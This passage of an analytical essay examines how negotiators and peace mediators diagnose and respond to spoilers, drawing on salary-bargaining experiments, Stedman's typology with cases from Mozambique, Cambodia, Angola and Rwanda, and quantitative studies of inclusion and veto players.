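Most negotiators judge their counterpart by impression rather than by formula, and that impression can be systematically wrong. In *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts* (Morris, Larrick and Su, 1999), 376 MBA students negotiated a salary in pairs, one as a recruiter and the other as a job candidate. The experimenters gave each candidate an alternative job worth about $85,000 or about $70,000. Afterwards, the recruiters rated the personality traits they would expect the candidate to show in future. They rated candidates with the better alternative as less agreeable, at 3.38 on a five-point scale against 3.65 for the others.

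That difference is small, but it grew in a second experiment with 210 students, where the better alternative was worth $10,000 more and the ratings were 3.16 and 3.81. Only 54% of the candidates with the better alternative reached a deal, compared with 98% of the others. On average, candidates with the better alternative would accept no less than about $98,000, while recruiters would pay no more than about $96,000. Many of the failed pairs probably had no salary that suited both sides, so neither side was blocking a deal.

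The candidates had filled in a personality questionnaire a week earlier, and their haggling depended far more on the alternative job than on how agreeable they were. The recruiters guessed that the alternative was worth about $96,000 when it was good and $84,000 when it was poor, but noticing this difference did little to soften their judgments of character. The more a candidate haggled, the more disagreeable the recruiter thought the candidate was, and the link between haggling and the guessed alternative was much weaker. One weakness is that the recruiters themselves reported how much the candidates had haggled, so annoyance could have affected both those reports and their judgments of character.

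Morris and colleagues also asked what the recruiters would do if they later worked with the candidate. Those who saw the candidate as disagreeable were more inclined to send a dispute to a third party than to talk it through. They also tended to recommend the candidate for jobs that require tough bargaining. Both choices would put the candidate in situations that reward inflexibility, which would seem to confirm the first impression. These answers were hypothetical, though, and the experiment did not track what happened later. In the first experiment, recruiters also saw candidates with uncertain alternatives as less emotionally stable, but the second experiment did not reproduce this.

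Character does matter in negotiation. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes an experiment in which students negotiated with every other member of a small group, using a different scenario each time. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores. The scores measured how much value people created and claimed, not whether they wanted an agreement, so the result is compatible with the salary experiments. It also suggests that comparing a party's conduct across several negotiations is a better way to judge it. If the party stalls only when it has a good alternative, its position probably explains the stalling. It is more reasonable to suspect a party of blocking if it stalls whether or not it has one.

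### Obstruction as a message

Some obstruction looks like sabotage because the obstructing party sacrifices something and cannot change the result. *Signaling through Obstruction* (Patty, 2016) models legislators who obstruct a proposal that is certain to pass. Voters can learn from this obstruction because it is wasteful.

Gibbs (2024), in *Senators use obstructions like the filibuster to signal policy priorities*, argues that obstruction can show voters which issues a party cares about most, which they can't observe directly. A minority in the US Senate can delay or block a vote by a filibuster, and ending the debate takes 60 votes out of 100. Suppose blocking a bill is worth 8 to a party that treats the issue as a priority and 2 to one that doesn't, and a filibuster takes up time worth 5 for other business. Only a party that treats the issue as a priority will filibuster, so its obstruction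 is an honest signal of a strong preference. If the lost time is worth only 1, both kinds of party will filibuster and voters learn nothing from it. Gibbs therefore expects that a return to filibusters in which senators must stand and talk, a reform meant to reduce obstruction, could make each one a more effective message.

If a party makes sacrifices to obstruct, the other negotiators have good evidence that it isn't bluffing. An opposition party may threaten to filibuster over an issue that is not worth the trouble, and in Gibbs's model the majority can call the bluff by introducing the bill. But a party that strongly wants better terms and a party that strongly wants no deal may both be willing to make large sacrifices. To tell them apart, the others have to find out whether any concession would end the obstruction.

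Parties also obstruct for leverage. *Limited Obstruction* (Fong and Krehbiel, 2018) shows that when making policy takes time and time is scarce, a right to delay gives considerable influence over the agenda, even without a veto. A party might therefore delay a bill it barely objects to in order to gain something on another one. If it drops its objection in return for an unrelated favour, it was probably obstructing for leverage.

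Patty finds that making legislators' individual actions more transparent can reduce overall welfare. A plausible reason is that an audience makes wasteful obstruction more worthwhile. This is an argument for private talks when a party is performing for its supporters. Negotiators should still keep a shared record of offers and votes, because without one they can't check their suspicions.

### Which mistake costs more?

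How sure the others need to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a party is a blocker, A the loss from treating an honest party as a blocker, and M the loss from treating a blocker as honest. Acting against the party makes sense when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which means:

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a blocker and making a false accusation are equally bad, action is justified once the probability that the party is a blocker passes 50%. That probability is 28% after five refusals, which is too low, and 67% after the party rejects everything it asked for, which is high enough. Acting after five refusals alone would be justified only if missing a blocker were at least about 2.6 times as bad as a false accusation.

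A false accusation can lose the others a deal that the accused party would have signed, and it can silence a justified objection. Hard bargainers are especially at risk because they behave much like blockers. In the experiments by Sarker and colleagues, AI agents usually identified the blocker within a few games, but one combination of model and scoring method did badly. Of those agents' votes on acceptable offers from parties they distrusted, only 27–30% were on the real blocker's offers, and most were on offers from honest hard bargainers. Human negotiators may be too suspicious as well. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) proposes that they expect less honesty from their counterparts than they get.

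Missing a blocker can lead to months of wasted concessions or, in a civil war, a return to fighting, which is why mediators argue so much over how to diagnose spoilers. If missing a blocker does twenty times as much harm as a false accusation, acting against a party is justified once the probability that it is a blocker exceeds about 5%. Where one party in ten is a blocker, this rule would justify acting against every party before any of them had refused anything. Excluding everyone would be absurd, so when the stakes are this high, it is sensible to take precautions that don't depend on identifying a blocker, such as monitoring all the parties equally or preparing an agreement that can survive the loss of any one of them. Measures aimed at a single party, such as excluding it, do much more harm if the suspicion is wrong, so they should require much stronger evidence.

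## How have mediators dealt with spoilers in peace processes?

The outside bodies that oversee peace agreements, which Stedman calls *custodians*, often have to act on suspicions they can't confirm. To guide them, he matched strategies to types of spoiler. Custodians can be states, international organizations or loose groups of both, and in the 1990s the main one was usually the United Nations.

### Sorting spoilers

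Spoilers can be inside or outside a peace agreement. An inside spoiler has signed but doesn't carry out what it promised. It wants the process to continue for as long as the process makes it stronger, so it complies just enough to look sincere while keeping its ability to fight. An outside spoiler never signed, because the other parties excluded it or it refused to join, and it tends to attack openly. Stedman lists its favourite methods as assassinating moderates, timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and making allies among conservatives in the army and police.

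A custodian also needs to know how many spoilers there are, since pressure that works on one may help another. The custodian must also know whether the trouble comes from a party's leader or its followers. A new leader can change the party's behaviour if the old one was the problem. In Zimbabwe's civil war, for example, a settlement became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of the government. When the trouble comes from the followers, a leader may want to honour an agreement but fear that they will turn on him.

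Stedman chooses a strategy mostly by the spoiler's type, meaning its goals and how firmly it holds them. A *limited* spoiler wants something that a settlement could include, such as safety for its followers or a share of power, although it may fight hard for that one demand. A *total* spoiler wants exclusive power and won't change its aims, however heavy its losses. A *greedy* spoiler expands its aims when it expects fighting to bring few losses and little risk, and reduces them when it expects heavy losses.

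In the example of five parties who can create 100 together, a limited spoiler is like the party that needs 30, because the others can satisfy it once they know the figure. A total spoiler is like the party that would get 120 without a deal, so no share of the 100 can satisfy it. The amount a greedy spoiler needs can change. It might be 30 while the opposing army is strong and 70 once that army has gone home, so an offer that would have been enough earlier becomes too small.

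### Three strategies

*Inducement* means giving the spoiler what it asks for. A party that says it is afraid gets protection, one that complains of unfair terms gets a larger share, and one that claims a just cause gets recognition. Stedman found that custodians tried this so often, without considering whether it suited the particular spoiler, that he calls it a "default mode".

*Socialization* means setting rules of acceptable behaviour for the party, such as respecting election results and human rights. The custodian rewards compliance, punishes violations and keeps trying to persuade the leaders and the public that the rules are worth having. The rewards may be the same as under inducement, but the party has to follow the rules to get them, rather than just make a new demand.

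*Coercion* covers several measures. Custodians occasionally threaten force, as NATO did with its air strikes on the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, or try to defeat a spoiler outright, as the UN did with the Somali warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed. More often they use what Stedman calls the *departing train*. The custodian declares the spoiler's demands illegitimate, sets a date, usually for an election, and goes ahead with or without the spoiler while protecting the parties that stay. The other common measure is a threat to *withdraw* peacekeepers. This punishes every party that wants them there, including those that have kept their word, and rewards any party that wants them gone.

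Stedman recommends inducement for a limited spoiler if the other parties can live with its demands. For a greedy spoiler, he recommends a long period of socialization. The custodian may need to offer some inducement to meet the spoiler's real security needs and use some coercion to set limits, but inducement alone will encourage it to ask for more. A total spoiler will take any concessions as gains and won't believe threats, so the custodian has to defeat it or continue the peace process without it. Few custodians are willing to fight, so they usually continue without the spoiler, which Stedman calls the "departing train" strategy.

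### Mozambique: money and recognition

Stedman's example of a limited spoiler is RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique that South Africa had trained and supported. It signed a peace agreement with the government in October 1992, after a war in which 800,000 people died. RENAMO had killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight, so many outsiders doubted that it meant to keep the agreement. It soon boycotted the process for three months. The mediators told the UN's special representative, Aldo Ajello, that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy. The leaders of neighbouring countries overcame their distaste and received him as a legitimate national figure.

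Ajello also had a $15 million fund from Italy, his home country, to help turn RENAMO into a political party, as the mediators had promised Dhlakama. He could choose when to spend it, and he used it to get RENAMO to comply with the agreement step by step. The fund was small compared with the $800 million the UN spent on the whole peace process, but RENAMO had few other sources of support. South Africa now wanted a settlement, and Mozambique had little that a guerrilla army could seize and sell.

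The payments did not end the obstruction. Dhlakama kept raising grievances, and Ajello gave in to several demands that went beyond the agreement. In October 1993 he threatened to withdraw the UN mission, which brought some progress, but the threat became less believable as the UN's spending rose and the election approached. RENAMO then tried to boycott the October 1994 election. Diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not accept obstruction, while the UN and the United States promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO took part, lost and took its seats in parliament.

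Stedman presents this as successful inducement, with a heavy emphasis on socialization. Within two years, though, custodians and neighbouring states had tried money, recognition, a threat to leave and a warning of worse consequences on the same party. The case shows that this combination can work, but not how much the $15 million contributed.

### Cambodia: one spoiler left behind, another appeased

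The Khmer Rouge was responsible for the deaths of nearly 2 million Cambodians during its three years in power. In October 1991 it signed the Paris peace agreement with three other factions, but when disarmament began in June 1992, it refused to take part. It demanded that the UN first dismantle the administration of the State of Cambodia, the faction that governed from Phnom Penh. It also wanted all "foreign forces" removed, a term it applied to ethnic Vietnamese civilians as well as soldiers.

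The deputy commander of the UN force, General Michel Loridon, wanted a show of strength. Yasushi Akashi, who headed the mission, and his force commander, General John Sanderson, opposed this because they expected the countries supplying the troops to reject a war. Akashi also feared that weakening the Khmer Rouge would tempt the State of Cambodia to seek outright victory. He first considered whether the UN could meet the Khmer Rouge's demands. Expelling the Vietnamese would have violated human rights, and the UN had far too few staff to replace a national administration. He concluded that the Khmer Rouge was trying to get what it had failed to win on the battlefield or in Paris.

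The UN therefore went ahead with the election planned for May 1993. It moved its troops to protect the vote, enlisted soldiers from the other factions and started a radio station to counter Khmer Rouge propaganda. China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's former patrons, publicly supported the election. The UN remained willing to let the Khmer Rouge take part, but the group stayed out. It stepped up its attacks in March and April without launching an offensive against the election itself. By 1997 it had split, and its own soldiers had deposed its leader, Pol Pot.

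This strategy made the UN dependent on the State of Cambodia to hold the election. During the campaign, the faction's security forces assaulted and murdered opponents, and Akashi mostly relied on private persuasion. When its party lost anyway, the faction alleged fraud and organized riots, and some of its officials declared that part of the country would secede. The UN accepted a coalition that gave the faction more power than its votes had earned. Stedman classes the State of Cambodia as a greedy spoiler and the UN's leniency as inducement. He thinks Akashi overlooked his leverage, since the faction also needed the UN to give it international legitimacy. In July 1997, the faction attacked the royalist party that had won the election and drove its leader into exile.

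### Angola: a better offer to a stronger army

Angola's 1991 peace agreement guaranteed nothing to the loser of the election. The government and UNITA had both rejected power-sharing because each expected to win. The two armies were supposed to demobilize before the vote, but by May 1992 only 6,000 of an estimated 160,000 soldiers had done so. The transition also shifted the military balance toward UNITA, whose troops stayed disciplined in their camps while the government's army suffered from desertion and drunkenness. UNITA's generals told their leader, Jonas Savimbi, that a surprise attack could take the country.

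In September 1992 President Eduardo dos Santos won about 49.5% of the vote and Savimbi 40%, which meant a second round. Savimbi alleged fraud, although the UN's quick count matched the official results, and sent his army across the countryside. American officials disagreed about what he wanted. Those in Luanda, the capital, thought he wanted complete power and recommended an ultimatum backed by military force. Those in Washington, where he had friends from years of American support, thought he wanted a better deal and pressed the Angolan government to share power with him.

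The offer failed and the war went on. Savimbi returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government had rearmed and reversed his gains, the UN had imposed sanctions on UNITA, and the United States had recognized the government. Stedman blames the decision to use inducement, which convinced Savimbi that other countries would tolerate his return to war.

### Rwanda: a threat to leave

The Arusha Accords of August 1993 provided for a coalition between the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel force of mostly Tutsi exiles. The agreement left out the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists with supporters in the army, and contained no plan for dealing with it. Habyarimana then stalled on forming the new government.

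In January 1994 the commander of the UN force, General Roméo Dallaire, warned headquarters that a defector had described militias trained for genocide and lists of moderate politicians to kill. Dallaire asked for better equipment and for permission to search for hidden weapons independently. Headquarters ignored the equipment request and allowed searches only with local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

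On April 5 the Security Council warned that the peacekeepers would leave unless the parties carried out the accords. Habyarimana agreed to do so the next day, and assassins killed him that night as he returned to the capital. The CDR and the Presidential Guard immediately began murdering moderate Hutu politicians, while their militias killed Tutsi throughout the country. Over 800,000 people died in less than three months.

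Stedman argues that the UN mistook two spoilers for one. Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who feared his own followers, and the UN's threat to leave swayed him. The CDR was a total spoiler with everything to gain from the UN's departure, so the same threat encouraged it. Stedman argues that only a larger and more active force that protected the moderates and disarmed the extremists might have prevented the killing.

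| Party | Stedman's type | Main strategy | Result | Means of fighting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO | Limited | Inducement and socialization | Success | Several thousand troops, no patron, little to sell |
| Khmer Rouge | Total | Departing train | Success | An army with income from gems and timber, but no more aid from China |
| State of Cambodia | Greedy | Inducement | Failure | An administration, an army and the police |
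| UNITA | Greedy | Inducement | Failure | An intact army, diamonds and foreign suppliers |
| CDR | Total | Threat of withdrawal | Failure | Militias and the Presidential Guard |

### Why custodians misread spoilers

Stedman blames the three failures on poor diagnosis and argues that custodians' habits contribute to it. US officials were slow to believe the worst of Savimbi because Washington had long supported him, and the French military had similar ties to Rwanda's Presidential Guard. UN staff assume that whoever signs an agreement does so in good faith, and they worry about looking partial if they criticize one side. Under pressure, a mission tends to reduce its many goals to one, as the UN did with the Cambodian election, and then overlook whatever might endanger that goal. Mediators also have a personal reason to think a spoiler's motives are negotiable, because otherwise they would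 have no job to do.

Two spoilers can also give each other an excuse to break an agreement. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge and the State of Cambodia each said it was breaking the agreement only because the other was. Such an excuse may be true, but a party that always meant to cheat can also use it.

In all three failures, someone closer to events seems to have read the situation better than those in charge. Dallaire sent his warning, American diplomats in Luanda distrusted Savimbi, and UN human rights officials in Cambodia protested about the State of Cambodia. But headquarters should not always defer to people on the ground. People who knew Mozambique well had warned that RENAMO's goals were not limited, and following their advice might have wrecked the one case in which inducement worked. A more modest precaution is to have someone with no stake in the agreement review the diagnosis, and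 to decide in advance what behaviour would change it.

### How much five cases can prove

Stedman counts a strategy as successful if the spoiler ended up weaker relative to its opponents. He could apply this measure before a war was over, but it doesn't directly measure whether the peace lasted or how many people died. It is also biased against inducement. A party that settles in return for a generous share of power may come out stronger than before, and the case would count as a failure even if the fighting ended for good. Inducing RENAMO counts as a success only if the army it gave up mattered more than the money and recognition it gained.

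Stedman calls his findings provisional and acknowledges several limits. All five cases come from the years just after the Cold War, and the UN was the main custodian in each. The cases also influenced one another, because some UN staff worked on more than one and Savimbi's return to war made diplomats in southern Africa more careful with RENAMO. None tests coercive diplomacy or an attempt to defeat the spoiler by force. His advice on greedy spoilers is also largely untested. Custodians tried inducement on both greedy spoilers and it failed, which counts against inducement but doesn't show that socialization would have worked.

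It is hard to assign parties to these types without knowing the outcome. Savimbi counts as greedy, which should mean that his aims shrank as costs rose. Yet Stedman also describes him as insensitive to cost, convinced that he had a right to rule all of Angola, and inclined to see the conflict as all-or-nothing, which sounds like a total spoiler. Stedman says he relied on evidence of intentions at the time, but informed observers then disagreed about both Savimbi and Dhlakama. A fairer test would ask people who don't know the outcomes to classify each party from the documents available before the crisis.

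Stedman also doesn't discuss what domestic parties that want peace can do. *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, a 2015 chapter by Miriam Fendius Elman for the Israeli security institute INSS, considers governments that face opponents at home. Opponents who can't use force may try to derail an agreement through the courts, the media and existing institutions. A democratic government has limited means of coercing them because it can't simply silence people who reject its peace policy.

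### Intentions or opportunity?

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major offered a rival account in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006), which gives more weight to relative power and opportunity than to intentions. On this view, a custodian should worry more about what a party could gain by breaking the agreement than about what it wants.

Stedman's own cases fit this account well. UNITA returned to war with an intact army and income from diamonds while its opponent's forces were falling apart. The State of Cambodia controlled the police and the administration. The CDR and its allies faced a small UN force that had no orders to stop them. RENAMO had a few thousand troops and no obvious way to pay for a new war. Stedman partly accepts this reasoning, writing that inducement might have worked on Savimbi if UNITA had been militarily weak and had depended on outsiders for all its rewards. Savimbi returned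 to the talks only after he had lost ground.

The Khmer Rouge is harder to explain by power alone. It had lost Chinese aid, and its patrons had accepted an election that would leave it isolated, so joining might have been safer. It stayed out, which looks more like the behaviour of a party that couldn't accept compromise, and fell apart within a few years. But it still had an army and money from gems and timber, so it may also have overestimated its chances. Rwanda provides some evidence that intentions matter too. Habyarimana and the extremists came from the same political camp and faced the same threat, yet he gave way and they attacked. But a UN withdrawal would also have affected their opportunities differently, since he needed protection and they wanted to act without interference.

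Five cases can't settle this, partly because the two explanations overlap. A greedy spoiler's aims, by definition, depend on opportunity. The explanations differ most clearly about a strong party with limited goals. When such a party could win more by fighting than it gets from an agreement that meets its demands, it should keep the agreement if intentions matter most and break it if power matters most. None of the five cases clearly involves a party like this.

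The practical advice differs as well. A custodian who follows Stedman will work to find out what each party wants. One who follows Greenhill and Major can do a good deal without knowing this, by cutting off the trade that pays for weapons and making sure no party reaches an election with an army able to reverse the result. In Angola that would have meant postponing the vote until far more than 6,000 soldiers had gone home. Such measures apply to all the parties, so they are a sensible first step when the diagnosis is uncertain. They don't help much once a spoiler is strong, as the State of Cambodia was.

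### Attacks meant to destroy trust

A small group too weak to win a war can still wreck an agreement between much larger ones. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, argue that extremists do this by exploiting uncertainty between the moderates on each side. They reject the common assumption that such violence is indiscriminate or irrational, and use a game-theoretic model to study how it interacts with mistrust.

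Suppose, for example, that a government is about to carry out an agreement with a rebel movement and thinks there is a 70% chance that the movement's leaders are sincere. It gains 20 if they are and loses 20 if they aren't, so it will go ahead as long as the chance stays above 50%. The leaders can prevent most attacks by their side if they try, so an attack gets through 20% of the time if they are sincere and 60% of the time if they aren't. A splinter group then bombs a market. The bombing cuts the odds that the leaders are sincere from 7:3 to 7:9, or a 44% chance, so the government pulls out.

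If the leaders have little control over the splinter group, an attack might get through 50% of the time when they are sincere and 60% when they aren't. The same bombing then lowers the probability that they are sincere only to 66%, and the government keeps negotiating. It would take five such attacks to bring it below 50%. Violence therefore does the most damage when people believe the moderates could have stopped it. A leader who boasts of complete control over his followers makes his side's promises look more valuable, but he also makes every attack look like his decision.

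| Attacks so far | Chance that leaders with strong control are sincere | Chance that leaders with weak control are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | 21% | 62% |
| 5 | 1% | 48% |

The extremists don't need to persuade anyone of their cause, and they gain even if the public hates them for the attack. They have the most reason to attack when an agreement is near, which fits Stedman's observation that outside spoilers time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks.

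Events around the Arusha Accords suggest that violence can erode trust between negotiating parties. In October 1993 Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi attempted a coup against its elected Hutu president, and the violence that followed killed between 50,000 and 100,000 people. Moderate Hutu politicians in Rwanda then became more suspicious of the RPF, even though the coup had happened in another country. The CDR later took the cruder approach of killing the moderates themselves, which trust between the two sides could not have prevented.

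Some agreements survive terrible attacks. The Omagh bombing of August 1998, the deadliest in thirty years of conflict in Northern Ireland, came a few months after the Good Friday Agreement but did not end it. The model can explain this if people did not hold the signatories responsible, but that explanation is easy to give once the outcome is known. A stronger test would be to measure, before any attack, how much control each side thinks the other's leaders have, and then see which agreements collapse.

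The remedy is to make an attack weaker evidence of bad faith. Both sides can announce beforehand that they expect attacks from groups outside the agreement. They can also share intelligence and investigate attacks jointly. If the moderates arrest the attackers, that is evidence of their good faith and may offset some of the damage.

### How often does spoiling happen?

Stedman chose cases in which a spoiler had already appeared, so they can't show how common spoilers are. Andrew Reiter's book *Fighting Over Peace* combines case studies with a dataset of civil-war peace agreements from the years after the Cold War. Its chapter *Where Spoiling Occurs* (Reiter, 2016) reports spoiling after 65 of 301 agreements (22%) and in 46 of 138 peace processes (33%), each of which can include several agreements.

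These figures also give a rough idea of how suspicious a custodian should be at the start. If three parties could spoil each agreement, and one does so in each of the 65 cases, about one party in fourteen is a spoiler. The share that wants no agreement at all must be smaller, because Reiter's count includes parties that only want different terms.

Reiter separates *termination spoiling*, which aims to end an agreement, from *modification spoiling*, which aims to change it. He finds that termination spoiling is used mainly by weak groups. Groups outside the agreement are more likely to attempt it, especially against comprehensive agreements and in conflicts without easily looted resources. Modification spoiling depends more on what is at stake, and is most likely after comprehensive agreements, in wars over control of the central government and in more open political systems.

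The result on weak groups complicates the argument that power explains spoiling. A strong party has more means to wreck an agreement, but it can often get what it wants by bargaining, while a weak outsider may have nothing to lose. The result on resources fits poorly with Stedman's emphasis on how diamonds kept UNITA fighting and a lack of valuable goods restrained RENAMO. Both could be right if resources make spoilers harder to stop but don't make spoiling more common. For example, a group that lives off a mine may tolerate an agreement that leaves the mine alone.

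Reiter also concludes that spoiling seriously threatens an agreement only in certain circumstances and can even strengthen peace in the longer run, according to *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*, Nascimento's (2018) review of his book. He treats spoiling as a bargaining tool that parties, not just extremists, use when other methods have failed. Spoiling could strengthen peace if a powerful group that nobody had consulted forces the signatories to revise the terms, since the new agreement would then have the support of a party that could have destroyed the old one.

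Nascimento lists four responses to spoilers that follow from Reiter's work: predicting and preventing spoiling, bringing selected potential spoilers into the agreement, continuing to negotiate, and coercion. This list leaves more room than Stedman's for renegotiation after the signing. Renegotiation makes sense if many spoilers want different terms, but it would have been dangerous in Rwanda, where the UN and the United States were still urging a ceasefire and a return to talks during the genocide.

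## Should likely spoilers be inside the talks or left out?

Including a likely spoiler in the talks may keep it from attacking the agreement, but the group can then stall the talks and, if decisions must be unanimous, veto the result. Mediators have no settled way to decide whether to include such groups. Salzman (2008), in *Armed Groups in Peace Processes*, looked at the talks that ended the Second Congolese War and found no clear strategy for deciding which armed groups got a seat. Lanz (2011), in *Who Gets a Seat at the Table*, describes similar disputes over Hamas, the Taliban and people whom the International Criminal Court has indicted.

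Supporters of inclusion argue that a party with a share in the agreement has something to lose by returning to war, and that its objections come out before the signing, when the others can still change the terms. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, quotes the political scientist Fen Osler Hampson, who thinks it "absolutely essential" that every warring party has a seat. She also quotes Roy Licklider, who urges mediators to resist an easy agreement with the moderates because such settlements are very likely to fail.

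The case for leaving likely spoilers out is that fewer parties are easier to satisfy and a party without a seat has no formal veto. Including a party is least useful when it prefers no deal at all. Including a controversial party can also drive others away.

### What a seat is worth

In the example of five parties who can create 100 together, the fifth could demand up to 60, because the other four would get only 10 each without it. If those four can instead create 80 together without the fifth, they won't accept less than 80 from a joint deal, so the fifth can demand at most 20. It still gets 10 if it stays outside, so any share between 10 and 20 would suit everyone.

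This assumes that the fifth party leaves the smaller deal alone. If it has a one-half chance of wrecking that deal, which would leave the four with 10 each, they can expect only 60 in total (half of 80 plus half of 40). Including the fifth party is now worth up to 40 to them. More generally, if an attack succeeds with probability q, the four expect 80 − 40q and the fifth can demand up to 20 + 40q.

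| Chance that the fifth party wrecks a deal among the other four | What the four expect without it | Most that it can demand to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20 |
| 25% | 70 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 40 | 60 |

A party that is certain to wreck the deal can demand 60, just as it could with a formal veto, so excluding it from the talks gains the others nothing. But the threat has to be credible. The fifth party may be bluffing if an attack is dangerous and would leave it with the same 10 it already has.

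The four can also protect their deal by hiring guards. Guards who reduce the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 25% raise the four's expected payoff by 10, so they are worth hiring for 8. They also lower the fifth party's maximum demand from 40 to 30. But the fifth party can demand another 4 for every ten percentage points it adds to its chance of success, so giving seats to whoever can do damage encourages groups to arm.

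Admitting a party with a veto is risky if the others don't know what it wants. Suppose they plan to give it 30 and keep 70, but there is a chance p that it secretly wants no deal, in which case the talks collapse and they get 40. They then expect 70 − 30p from admitting it. If they go ahead without it and an attack has a one-half chance of succeeding, they expect 60. Admitting it is therefore better for them only if p is below one third.

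But a party determined to prevent agreement will probably also try harder to wreck one from outside. If it would certainly succeed, the four get 40 whether they invite it or not. Inviting it also becomes much safer if the four agree at the start to sign their own deal if the fifth party stalls. If they guess wrong about it, they then lose some time instead of the whole agreement.

### More veto players, longer wars

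Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, used monthly data on all the parties to each civil war that began after the Second World War and found a strong correlation between a war's duration and its number of veto players. He argues that wars with more veto players last longer because there are fewer agreements that all the parties would accept, and each party knows less about what the others want and can do. He also points to alliances that shift during the talks and a greater incentive to hold out.

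The number of agreements acceptable to everyone can fall steeply as parties are added. If each party independently has an 80% chance of accepting a given draft, two parties would both accept it 64% of the time, but five would all accept it only 33% of the time.

Cunningham's book *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* covers over 200 wars. In the chapter *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace* (2012), Cunningham reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. For illustration, suppose that one in ten wars with two veto players lasts that long, and that a war's chance of ending is the same every year. Wars with two veto players would then have about a 16% chance of ending in any year, and wars with four about 7%. Cunningham also finds that wars with more veto players kill more people,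 are more likely to involve genocide, and are followed by shorter periods of peace.

Part of the correlation could run the other way, because a long war gives groups more time to form, split and attract foreign backers. Monthly data help because they show how many parties were fighting at each point, not just by the end. But they don't rule out a common cause, such as a state too weak to defeat rebels or stop new ones from appearing.

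Cunningham counts parties that can block a settlement, and a rebel army that can fight on keeps that power even if it isn't invited to the talks, so his results don't justify leaving armed groups out either. They do support reducing the number of real vetoes, for instance by persuading groups to merge or foreign governments to stop backing them. They also weigh against giving a veto to a party that couldn't block a settlement before.

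Outsiders often make these decisions. *Designing peace processes in multi-party civil wars* (Cunningham, 2011) compares Rwanda and Burundi and concludes that international actors had substantial influence over who took part, the agenda and the commitment to enforce the terms. A comparison of two countries can show how those choices matter, but it is too small to establish which choice usually works.

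### Agreements that leave some groups out

Nilsson tested the case for inclusion more directly. Her data cover 82 peace agreements in 40 internal conflicts and track the parties' behaviour up to the end of 2004. She counts peace as broken when fighting between the government and a rebel group kills at least 25 people in a year, starting from the year after the agreement.

She measures peace in two ways. One counts only fighting between parties that signed, and the other also counts fighting with groups that didn't. In Colombia, for example, the EPL, a rebel group, signed an agreement with the government in 1991, and the two did not fight at that level again until 2004. The peace lasted 13 years by the narrower measure but failed at once by the broader one, because the FARC and the ELN, two larger groups that had not signed, kept fighting.

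In conflicts with several rebel groups, the risk of any renewed fighting was 84% higher after an agreement that left someone out than after one that everyone signed. But Nilsson found no significant increase in fighting among the signatories. She also found that individual groups that had not signed were twice as likely to fight as those that had. By a rougher estimate, a signatory could expect about eight years of peace and a non-signatory about two.

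Her explanation is that before signing, a government and a rebel group know who is missing and usually expect the missing party to keep fighting. If they sign anyway, they have already taken those attacks into account. In the Philippines, the government and the Moro National Liberation Front kept the agreement they signed in 1996, while two other groups fought on. In Burundi, three rebel groups that signed in 2000 did not go back to war, although two others never stopped.

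This fits Kydd and Walter's account of how extremists destroy trust, since the signatories learn little about each other from an attack that everyone expected from a known outsider.

The evidence that signatories are unaffected is weaker than it sounds, because Nilsson observed only 29 cases in which signatories went back to fighting. The test statistics she reports allow a rough calculation of the range of effects that her data can't rule out:

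| Comparison in Nilsson's data | Estimated change in the risk of fighting | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Partial instead of full agreement, all parties | +84% | +10% to +210% |
| Partial instead of full agreement, signatories only | −25% | −60% to +40% |
| Group that did not sign instead of one that did | +100% | +30% to +210% |
| Signatories when an outside group fights on | +5% | −60% to +170% |

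The last row matters most for the theory, but its range is wide. Attacks by outsiders might have no effect on the signatories, or they might more than double the risk. The 84% figure also loses statistical significance when Nilsson controls for the number of parties in a different way, although she prefers her original method because agreements between only two parties include everyone by definition.

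Her study counts a group as excluded if it did not sign the agreement, whether the others barred it or it turned down an invitation. The results therefore can't show what would have happened if mediators had invited more groups to the talks.

### The groups left out are different

Groups that sign an agreement probably differ from those that don't. In a hypothetical set of 100 rebel groups, 50 are moderate and 50 are extreme. Whether or not they sign, 20% of the moderate groups and 60% of the extreme ones go back to war. If 40 moderate groups and 10 extreme ones sign, 14 of the 50 signatories go back to war (28%), compared with 26 of the 50 non-signatories (52%). The non-signatories go back to war almost twice as often, close to what Nilsson found, even though signing has no effect in this example.

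The bias can also run the other way. Governments sometimes ignore a group because it is too weak to matter, and such a group may do little fighting afterwards. If many excluded groups are this weak, a simple comparison will make exclusion look safer than it would be for a strong group. Nilsson mentions such marginal groups, and notes that selection is a problem if the same factor explains both why parties sign and why they keep the peace.

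Selection also affects her result on signatories. Parties that expect an outsider to ruin their deal may never sign one, so the partial agreements in the data are probably those with the best prospects. That would explain why the signatories kept to their agreements, but it wouldn't show that any pair of moderates could safely sign one. Full agreements may be biased in the opposite direction. Nilsson suggests that some parties sign them only under pressure from a third party and return to war once the pressure ends.

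Researchers could learn more from groups that were left out of an agreement for reasons unrelated to their intentions. Lanz mentions one possible source of such cases, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which left mediators unsure how far they could deal with groups on the American list of terrorist organizations. A change in the law can affect contact with several groups at once, whatever each of them wants. But governments list groups partly for being violent, so researchers would have to compare the same groups before and after the change, or compare groups with similar records.

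Nilsson's data also don't include conflicts where nobody signed anything, so she can't say whether a partial agreement is better than none. A mediator choosing between a partial deal and continued war needs that comparison.

### When a party is really two parties

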